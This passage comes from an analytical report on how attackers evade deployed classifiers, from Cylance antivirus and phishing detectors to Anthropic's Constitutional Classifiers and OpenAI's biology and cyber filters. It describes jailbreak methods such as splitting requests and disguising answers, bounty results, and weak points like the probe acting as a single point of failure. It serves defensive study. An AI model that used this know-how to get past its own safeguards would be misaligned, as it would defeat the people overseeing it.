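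That last point is weaker than it sounds, because if most updates concern new spam campaigns, a copy can stay roughly accurate on ordinary words for much longer than five minutes. A better argument is that the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine, which adjusts its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy trained on mail to nonexistent addresses would predict its scores poorly. Graham made much the same argument about personal spam filters in 2002.

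The ATLAS case describes malicious emails that the live system did not detect. Proofpoint's account implies that a good score from one engine often wouldn't have been enough to get an email through. Neither the CVE description nor Proofpoint's response gives a success rate, so it's unclear how many disguised emails would have reached a typical customer's inboxes.

The main fix was to reject mail to nonexistent addresses at the filter, so that no server behind it would send the scores back. Customers could also remove the scores from the header, which Proofpoint says has no effect on how well the product works. Customers had to change both settings themselves, and Proofpoint had already recommended the first as good practice. The leak therefore depended on how each customer had set up its mail servers as well as on Proofpoint's design.

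### Cylance's favourite video game

Cylance's antivirus program used a neural network to detect malicious files. Like Chrome's filter, it ran on customers' computers, where researchers could study it. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber reported that the model had a strong bias towards one video game. If they added text from the game to the end of a malicious file, the program often classified the file as harmless, even though the malicious part hadn't changed.

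SC Media, a security news site, reported that Cylance had put some of the game's files on an approved list, perhaps because the antivirus kept flagging them by mistake. That seems to have started the bias, and the model ended up treating features of those files as strong evidence that any file containing them was safe. Lowd and Meek exploited the same weakness with lists of good words, but here one game supplied all the good words an attacker needed.

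Accounts differ on how well the trick worked. The researchers reported, in a summary reposted by the AI Incident Database, that it succeeded on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a set of 384 malicious files. SecurityWeek gives the second figure as over 83%. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives it as about 85%, and reports that the trick had a success rate of only 50% in Cylance's own tests.

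Even the lower figure is bad. If five malicious programs each had an independent 50% chance of getting through, at least one would work 97% of the time. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies and researchers handle security flaws, concluded that an attacker would need little effort or skill whichever figure was right.

Skylight published its findings on 18 July without giving Cylance time to prepare a fix, though it held back some details. Cylance disputed that Skylight had found a "universal bypass" and sent customers a patch automatically on 21 July. The patch checked files for signs of this kind of tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to abuse.

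Cylance said this fully solved the problem. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published trick and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features were "almost certainly" enough for an attacker to fool the model. It based this on the record of similar models in image recognition, but said it knew of no public evidence on whether files are as easy to manipulate as images. It advised against depending on the model. Customers could have an email server or web proxy check files before they reached the computer, and antivirus makers could keep using fixed rules and signatures of known malware alongside machine learning.

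### What real phishing pages did

Researchers carried out all of the attacks above. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked whether criminals do anything similar. They first searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real case in which an attacker had used gradients or the optimised inputs that researchers study.

They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing pages had scored so close to the detector's decision boundary that human experts had to review them. Most were simply unlike anything in the training data. From the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues selected a small sample and tried to work out what had confused the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reproduce the results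 for 100 pages. These were the most common tactics:

| Apparent tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an unusual style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropped images | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |

Some pages used more than one of these tactics. The detector compared pages by appearance, and nearly all of the tactics interfere with the name or logo it would compare. A phisher could guess that a detector checks logos without querying it.

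Two researchers inferred the tactics from the finished pages, so some may not have been deliberate. A blurry logo, for example, may be the result of carelessness. It's also uncertain how many of the pages got through. Yuan and colleagues describe all 9,000 as misses, but Apruzzese and colleagues describe them as cases the detector couldn't classify confidently and passed to human reviewers. If the reviewers caught them in time, the tactics defeated the model but didn't get the pages past the company's defences.

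A phishing page that gets past every check still has to fool a person. Yuan and colleagues showed 470 people a mixture of real and fake pages. People recognised the phishing pages that had got past this commercial detector as fake more often than they recognised ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also tested four alterations of their own. Three fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did, but added typos made the page easier to recognise as fake. Crude tricks are easy for phishers to make, but they can reduce how many people they fool.

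### Why guessing came before searching

At the research seminar that led to the Apruzzese paper, several people from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues attribute this mostly to cost, since criminals choose the cheapest method that works, and decades-old tricks still work. They quote a comment that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that can produce many different attacks, rather than computing an optimised input. The attacks must have no obvious feature in common, because defenders would use it to block them all.

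Real systems also give an attacker less information than a laboratory model does. Facebook's spam detection had four layers, and the first ones were meant to stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn from repeated queries. Only a few events reached the deep learning model at the end. The response combined several layers and came after a delay, so a spammer whose post disappeared couldn't easily tell which layer had caught it or which part of the post had triggered the removal.

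Expertise can also make up for a lack of queries. In a 2021 contest, described in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, contestants had to get 10 phishing pages past 7 classifiers without changing how the pages looked. Ties on points went to the team with fewer queries. The winning team used 320 queries, an average of fewer than five for each combination of page and classifier. The third-place team used 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on what they already knew about phishing.

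The winners were the last to submit their solution, while the third-placed team was the first. Using fewer queries seems to have taken more time, which query counts don't measure. This tradeoff limits how much an operator can achieve by discouraging queries. Suspending accounts after repeated flags works less well against attackers who can guess right within a few attempts than against those who have to search.

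This evidence doesn't rule out probing by criminals. A phisher who puts up a page, sees a browser block it, changes the logo and tries again is probing by hand, without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could also try random changes and keep the best one at each step. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could tell from the odd-looking pages in the 2022 sample whether someone had used a systematic search to design them. They also allow that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

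### Newer evidence, and what never gets published

Simple tricks still worked in 2026. *TraceScope* (2026) tested logo-based phishing detectors on phishing pages that had no logo, such as a generic warning about a restricted account. The detectors caught between 0% and about 12% of these pages, while a new system that also checks what a page does when someone interacts with it caught 56%. Some attackers had put their scams on Google Forms so that filters that judge a page by its web address would find a trusted address.

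There is less evidence about more systematic attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't an independent finding. The paper also argues that the most practical attacks on these detectors make simple changes blindly, because outsiders usually can't query the detectors.

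*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu, 2025) tested query attacks on commercial image services and found them less effective than published results suggest. Papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, partly because researchers tested the attacks on local models and made mistakes that exaggerated their success. The newer attack by Liu and colleagues did need few queries on commercial services, so the gap between published results and performance on real services may be narrowing for images.

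The argument about effort could also become outdated, because it assumes that building an attack tool takes skilled people a lot of time. If AI can do that engineering with little human effort, criminals have less reason to stick to blurry logos, and evidence from 2022 becomes a poor basis for predicting what they will do next.

It is harder to establish how often criminals already do this, because the published cases are a biased sample. Suppose ten teams each try to break a different antivirus program and only one succeeds. If that team gives a conference talk and the other nine publish nothing, readers see one attempt and one success. Criminals have a reason to hide their successes, since a working method is more useful while nobody else knows about it, so the best attacks may be the least likely to appear in any database.

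The 9,000 phishing pages have a similar problem, even though they came from real attackers. The company collected them because its detector classified them with low confidence. If a phisher had searched systematically and found a page that the detector accepted with high confidence, that page would not be in the sample. The sample can show that low-effort tricks cause problems for a modern detector, but it would look much the same whether sophisticated attacks were absent or very successful.

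The three product cases are better evidence of how attacks work than of how common they are. They show that outsiders with modest resources can defeat a deployed classifier, and that the information it reveals greatly affects how easily they can do so.

Operators can measure how much their filters miss by reviewing a random sample of the requests they pass, but the sample must be large when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a filter misses 5% of those, about one request in 200,000 is a harmful one that gets through. A team that carefully reviewed 10,000 passed requests would have about a 5% chance of finding one.

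## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in early 2025, are meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has offered hundreds of people money to break them, and has published how many queries they sent and how often they succeeded. Reports of broken phishing and antivirus filters, by comparison, rarely include the number of failed attempts. Anthropic published a redesign in January 2026, after testers had found weaknesses in the first version, which was also expensive to run.

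The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone without training would need detailed answers to many different questions to make such a weapon, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that worked on only a few of the questions would be of little use to them.

### Training on written rules

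The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules for what the classifiers should block and allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with buying restricted chemicals. Anthropic gives the rules to a language model it hasn't trained to refuse, which writes examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers. Anthropic then has these examples translated, reworded and put in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting real ones.

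The first system used two language models as classifiers. One read the request, and the other read only the answer, updating its score after every token (a word or part of a word). If the score crossed the threshold, the service cut the answer off at that point. Either classifier could stop an exchange on its own, so this was a parallel arrangement.

In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded when Claude had only its own training to protect it, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers in place, according to Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the system. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure is uncertain because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations.

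### What happened when people attacked it

Sharma and colleagues had already invited 405 people to try to jailbreak a prototype, and 183 of them actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none of the reported jailbreaks got answers to all ten questions. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even across all of their own reports.

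The prototype got this result while refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Nobody could sell a service that refused so much, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable version would work.

Sharma and colleagues also use the figure of six out of ten to illustrate why partial success may not be enough. If a project needs ten detailed answers and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is

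$$0.6^{10}\approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. The calculation assumes that success on one question doesn't make success on the next more likely. A universal jailbreak would break exactly that assumption.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version designed to block questions about chemical weapons to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight of them. The 339 people who got past the first question held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. Each needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

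Participants had advantages a real attacker would lack. They learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody building a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, participants who had obtained answers to seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. A jailbreak that worked on most questions still had to be adapted to new ones.

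*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave government testers in the United States and Britain its classifiers' scores, along with internal documents and unguarded models to practise on. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing the specific flaw. Scores made the paid prediction services much easier to copy, and Anthropic believes they helped here too, but the testers had so much other access that we can't tell how much the scores contributed.

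### Reading the request and the answer together

The first system's main weakness was that neither classifier could connect the request with the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, who describe the redesign, found two kinds of attack that exploited this. Some split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier without access to the request.

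These tricks also make the model's answers worse. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49.0%. Because the size of the drop varies, an attacker may be able to find other tricks that reduce accuracy less.

The redesign replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then, with the request still in context, reads the answer as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues didn't need a new training method, because their existing input classifier already worked well when they gave it both the request and the answer. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair because a larger model now had to read the answers.

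In another bug bounty, participants found high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about half as often as in the earlier design. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

### Two stages to save compute

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1, the average cost of this cascade is

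$$\tfrac{1}{3}+0.10\times 1\approx 0.43$$

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Making the second stage even more selective would therefore save little. The remaining expense was the small model that had to read everything.

The production version replaces that small model with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. Average compute falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

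### How the probe works

As Claude processes each token, every layer of its network produces thousands of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t=W^\top\psi_t+b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all layers at token $t$, $W$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. A score $z_t$ of zero means the probe estimates a 50% chance of harm, and higher scores mean a higher chance.

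The only extra work is the multiplying and adding. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes

$$2\times 46\times 4{,}096\approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder than running it because each training label classifies a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score the exchange token by token, before it is complete. Cunningham and colleagues changed ordinary training in two ways to deal with this.

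The first change smooths the scores by averaging the last $M$ of them:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

They set $M$ to 16. If one odd token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the odd token alone doesn't make the exchange look harmful. In deployment, the probe uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens. This has much the same effect and requires storing only one number between tokens.

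The second change gives some tokens more weight than others when computing the penalty for wrong scores:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/T}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s/T}}$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\ell$ is the standard cross-entropy penalty, which grows as a score moves toward the wrong label. The constant $T$, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on the highest scores.

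An example shows what the weights do. An exchange starts innocently and then turns suspicious, with smoothed scores of −3, −3, 2 and 3 at four points.

| Weighting | Penalty if the exchange is harmful | Penalty if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All points equal | 1.57 | 1.32 |
| Higher scores weighted more | 0.08 | 2.79 |

With equal weights, the probe gets a large penalty on a harmful exchange even though it gave the harmful part high scores. Nearly all of that penalty comes from the low scores for the innocent opening, so training would teach the probe to flag innocent openings. The new weights give the opening only 0.4% of the total weight, and the penalty almost disappears. If a harmless exchange got the same scores, the two high scores would carry nearly all the weight and the penalty would more than double. The heavier penalty suits a classifier that can interrupt an answer at any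 token, because a single false alarm can interrupt a harmless answer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, leaving out those from anyone whose attacks had appeared in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small language model it would replace and almost as well as the second-stage classifier. Dropping either training change made the probe worse, as did reading fewer layers. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did.

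### Combining the two scores

When the probe's score crosses the escalation threshold, the second classifier reads the exchange too. The system then combines the scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The examples below use made-up thresholds. The probe escalates anything above −2, and the service refuses anything with a final score above 0.

| Probe | Second classifier | Final score | Outcome |
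|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −0.35 | Answered |
| −1 | 3 | 0.80 | Refused |
| −1 | 1 | −0.10 | Answered |
| −3 | would give 5 | would be 0.60 | Answered, never escalated |

The second classifier clears a false alarm in the first row and catches an exchange in the second row that the probe alone would have let through. The last exchange would also have ended in a refusal if the second classifier had received it.

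An attacker who lowers the probe's score therefore benefits in two ways. The exchange is less likely to reach the second classifier, and if it does, the low probe score still reduces the total. Lowering the probe's score by one point offsets about 1.2 points on the second classifier's score.

Anthropic ran this system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 550 and the system as a whole flagged about 5 for refusal.

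### How much the bounty results can show

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems by high-risk vulnerabilities per query. The last column is a calculation of how precisely each count estimates the underlying rate.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
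| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate rests on a single finding. Suppose that vulnerabilities turn up at random, at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per query. The number found in $n$ queries then follows a Poisson distribution:

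$$P(k)=\frac{(\lambda n)^k e^{-\lambda n}}{k!}$$

The interval excludes rates so low that there would be less than a 2.5% chance of finding as many vulnerabilities as people did, and rates so high that there would be less than a 2.5% chance of finding as few. With one vulnerability found, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, a range that includes the estimated rate of every other system in the table.

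If the production version were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, the six vulnerabilities found in the two systems would fall at random among their 767,000 combined queries, and the production version would have one or none about 51% of the time. Comparing the production version with the oldest design in the same way gives about 15%. Even if nobody had found a vulnerability in the production version's 198,000 queries, a rate of up to 1.5 per 100,000 would have remained plausible.

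The data give some support to reading both sides of the exchange. All three newer systems do this, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the newer systems' favor between 4% and 5% of the time.

The true uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest. The queries aren't independent, because one person may send thousands while refining a single attack. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the contests for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000 while paying less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Better-prepared participants would make the newer systems look weaker, but the lower rewards for partial success may have led to fewer reports.

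The time attackers needed doesn't clearly show which system is stronger either. The one attack on the production version took 30 hours, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system lasted that long before its first vulnerability was found. But the fastest of thirteen attacks will tend to be quicker than a single attack, even if the systems are equally strong. The average for the two-stage cascade was 33 hours.

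Four universal jailbreaks of the oldest design and one of the exchange classifier got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. No attack on the production version did. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but the standard there was stricter, requiring about as much detail as an unguarded model gives on every question. The bounty shows only what its participants could do, because according to a footnote, experts working outside it did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

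Compute and refusals are much easier to measure.

| System | Compute, with the oldest design at 100 | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is clearly large, though the fall in refusals is smaller than it may seem. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the oldest design in this table already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the production version refuses slightly more than the two before it. These rates also depend on the subject and the threshold. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% for Claude Fable 5, a later model, to reduce false positives.

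### Is the probe a single point of failure?

No other classifier in the cascade can block an exchange that the probe doesn't escalate. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues of classifiers that use little compute, warned about this.

Two features make this weakness harder to exploit. The escalation threshold is so low that the probe escalates about 110 times as many exchanges as the system refuses. An attacker therefore has to push the score much lower than if the probe refused requests itself. The probe also keeps scoring while Claude writes its answer, so a jailbreak has to keep the score low throughout the exchange.

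Another advantage is that outsiders can't see the activations, so they can't calculate which change to a request would lower the score. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are harder to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible, since Claude has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer, and its activations should reflect that meaning. But the probe computes a fixed weighted sum of the activations, using weights that Anthropic trained on known kinds of attack, so a new disguise might not raise the score.

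Using hidden activations also doesn't stop an attacker from trying different wordings and watching for refusals. Rewriting requests as stories got many of them past Google DeepMind's probe. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Their probes read only the request and work on a different model, so the same may not be true of Claude's, but these results are a reason not to assume that probes are hard to fool.

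Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with the second classifier's than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. This weaker correlation makes averaging the scores helpful for exchanges that reach the second stage, but it also means that the probe will probably pass some exchanges that the second classifier would have caught.

That comparison also comes from fixed data, as does much of the case for the probe.

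| Finding | Tested on |
|---|---|
| First system cuts jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% | Generated prompts |
| Probe nearly matches the second-stage classifier | Attacks that people had aimed at other systems |
| Probe and second classifier make less similar errors | The same attacks |
| Exchange classifier is harder to break than separate classifiers | People attacking each system |
| Production version has one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries | People attacking the complete system |

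Attackers wrote the attacks in the second and third rows to get past other classifiers, so they had no reason to look for wording that this probe would miss. The final bounty tested the complete system, but it was too small to show whether replacing the first-stage language model with a probe made the cascade easier to break.

Attackers have also improved since then. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had beaten the best human bounty entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. The comparisons covered eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. An outsider might not have the same access and could lose an account during the attack. Still, a count based on what people found by hand is now a poor guide to what a determined attacker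 could find. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar result in 2026, which the section on monitoring covers.

If a request gets past the classifiers, Claude's own training may still lead it to refuse, but this adds little protection against a skilled attacker. On a sample of prompts from the first bounty, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier too cut it to 0.5%.

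Anthropic's other defences mostly work after the model has answered. More powerful classifiers check traffic later, when speed matters less. The company also pays for reports of jailbreaks and searches for them on forums and black markets. It can then retrain the classifiers. In a test on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, training on variations of the earlier half cut attack success on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took under an hour to train, although deploying one can take days. Retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

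Whether this is fast enough depends on what the attacker needs. Anthropic assumes that making one of these weapons would take dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for only a few days would be of limited use. In 2025 it expected that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten. An attacker with a prepared list of questions could get a lot done in one such day, and Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against attackers who need only a little guidance.

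Classifiers can also fail without anyone fooling them. During the first bounty, an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A much larger lapse came to light in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the biological weapons classifiers had been off for contractors' traffic for 11 months. No bounty would have revealed this, because participants attack a service with the classifiers running.

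## OpenAI's topic filter and rerouting to weaker models

Like Anthropic, OpenAI puts a lightweight classifier in front of a more thorough one. OpenAI's first classifier estimates only whether a conversation is about biology, rather than whether it is harmful, as Anthropic's does. A second model then decides whether the conversation is dangerous. In 2026 OpenAI extended its safeguards to cyberattacks, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary work. At first, the extended safeguards rerouted some programmers to a weaker model without notice. OpenAI has since come to rely more on knowing who the user is.

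### A biology filter in two tiers

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes this arrangement. It is the system card (a safety report published with a model) for a July 2025 product that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to apply safeguards as if it could. It took the same approach to its main reasoning model a month later, according to the *GPT-5* system card.

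A fast topical classifier scans the user's messages and the agent's calls to outside tools and final answer. It sends anything about biology to a reasoning monitor, a language model that reasons about the content before classifying it. The monitor checks for help with making weapons and for "high-risk dual-use" help, such as practical advice on modifying a pathogen, which a vaccine researcher might also want. It can let general scientific explanations through.

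OpenAI published recall and precision for each tier. Recall is the share of relevant content that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant.

| Tier | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Anything about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons help or high-risk dual-use help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Dangerous content has to trigger both tiers before the system blocks it, so the combined catch rate is roughly

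$$0.960\times 0.838\approx 0.804$$

or 80%. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI tested the tiers on different data. It tested the topical classifier on a sample resembling real traffic, and the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The monitor would probably catch more than 83.8% of plainly worded dangerous requests. The topical classifier may do better on dangerous content too, since a detailed laboratory procedure is easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about vitamins. But an attacker who adapted to the current version could push either figure down.

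The topical classifier's low precision matters little, because its false positives only use extra computing time. If 2% of a million messages were about biology, it would escalate about 19,200 of those 20,000 messages along with 6,900 others, and the monitor would still check only 2.6% of traffic. The monitor's false positives, however, block legitimate answers. For every 100 dangerous items in its test, it would catch 84 and wrongly flag 46 others, although many of those were designed to be borderline.

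The agent's own training is a further defence. Without either tier, the agent gave safe responses to 87.9% of challenging prompts written by testers with relevant PhDs. If its failures were independent of the monitor's, about 2.4% of such prompts would get a dangerous answer past both. This estimate is optimistic because a convincing cover story might work against both the agent and the monitor. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside critique, calls the training and the monitor "moderately robust" and warns that sophisticated users may well have more success.

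### Why a topic is harder to hide than a purpose

An attacker can disguise the purpose of a request about a pathogen, because the same facts can appear in a vaccine study, a safety course or a thriller. Google DeepMind's probe missed far more cyberattack requests after another model rewrote them as stories. Similar rewriting is less effective against a topical classifier, because a story about growing bacteria is still about biology.

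Hiding the topic from the classifier also tends to obscure it for the model. If the model does decode the disguise but replies in plain language, the classifier can detect the topic in the reply. The attacker therefore needs the model to disguise its reply too, which somewhat lowers the quality of the answer.

A classifier that checks only for a broad topic also reveals less to the sender. A delay it causes suggests that the request was about biology, which the sender already knew, but not that its wording looked dangerous.

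The approach is less effective for work that only partly involves the filtered topic. A biological weapons project also involves chemistry, engineering, purchasing and data analysis, and some steps contain little recognisable biology. An agent can spread its work over many tool calls, each of which may look like ordinary code. A powerful model may also follow an obscure reference that a small classifier doesn't recognise.

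When the topical classifier escalates a request, the reasoning monitor, a more capable model, still has to judge whether the request is harmful. Most of the misses in the 80% estimate come from the monitor. A perfect topical classifier would raise the total only to 83.8%, while a perfect monitor would raise it to 96%.

The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and all seven later worked on early versions of the agent. The institute could read the monitor's reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policy, which a real attacker couldn't. OpenAI patched the attacks but doesn't say which tier they had defeated. FAR.AI, a safety research group, spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers but not all. OpenAI also warns in the system card that relying heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and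 tool use makes that monitoring a "potential single point of failure".

### What changed by GPT-6

By September 2026, OpenAI was using the same two tiers for biology and cybersecurity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a first tier with more than one topical classifier. Some are updated versions of the older kind, and others read the protected model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does. A conversation goes to the second tier if any of these classifiers flags it.

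This puts classifiers in parallel at the point where a miss does the most damage. If two topical classifiers each missed 4% of relevant content, both would miss the same 0.16% if their errors were independent, and about 2.1% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. On the 2025 figures, even a joint miss rate of 0.16% would raise the system's total catch rate by only about three percentage points. The benefit would be larger during an attack, because a disguise that gets past one classifier may not get past the other.

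For higher-risk uses only, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers that check for harmful content as the model writes. If the activations look suspicious, the system pauses the output while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. This can stop a harmful answer before the user sees much of it. But an attacker who notices the pause learns more than they would from an escalation triggered by topic alone, because the pause also depends on signs of harm.

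The second tier is now a specially trained "safety reasoner", which OpenAI found about as good as the one it used for GPT-5.5. The clearest published gains are in the model's own refusals. Without the monitors, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trains these refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

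SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested the model with safeguards switched on.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, of harmless requests | 99.0% | 95.3% |

The newer system refused many more of the requests SecureBio wanted it to refuse, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Both results come from fixed questions, with no attacker adapting to the answers.

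To test adaptive attacks, OpenAI told four private red-teaming companies which stage had blocked each attempt. OpenAI says this let them probe likely weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it get forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own automated searches, which could also see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and OpenAI then added defences against them. One part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-chip time, not counting the attacking models, so few outsiders could match its resources.

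### Rerouting from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2

A topical filter works best when the topic is rare. People rarely ask a coding tool about biology, but security comes up constantly in programming, and fixing a flaw often starts with the same steps as exploiting it.

OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026 and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back full API access at launch, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. In Codex, classifiers looked for suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. A month later, OpenAI extended its cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026).

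Rerouting is milder than refusal because a wrongly flagged programmer still gets an answer, but that only helps if the programmer knows a different model gave it. OpenAI said at the time that the request logs would show which model had responded, but only the latest test version of its command-line program displayed a notice. Other versions were due to get one "in the next few days". Until then, most affected users had to check the logs or guess from the quality of the answers.

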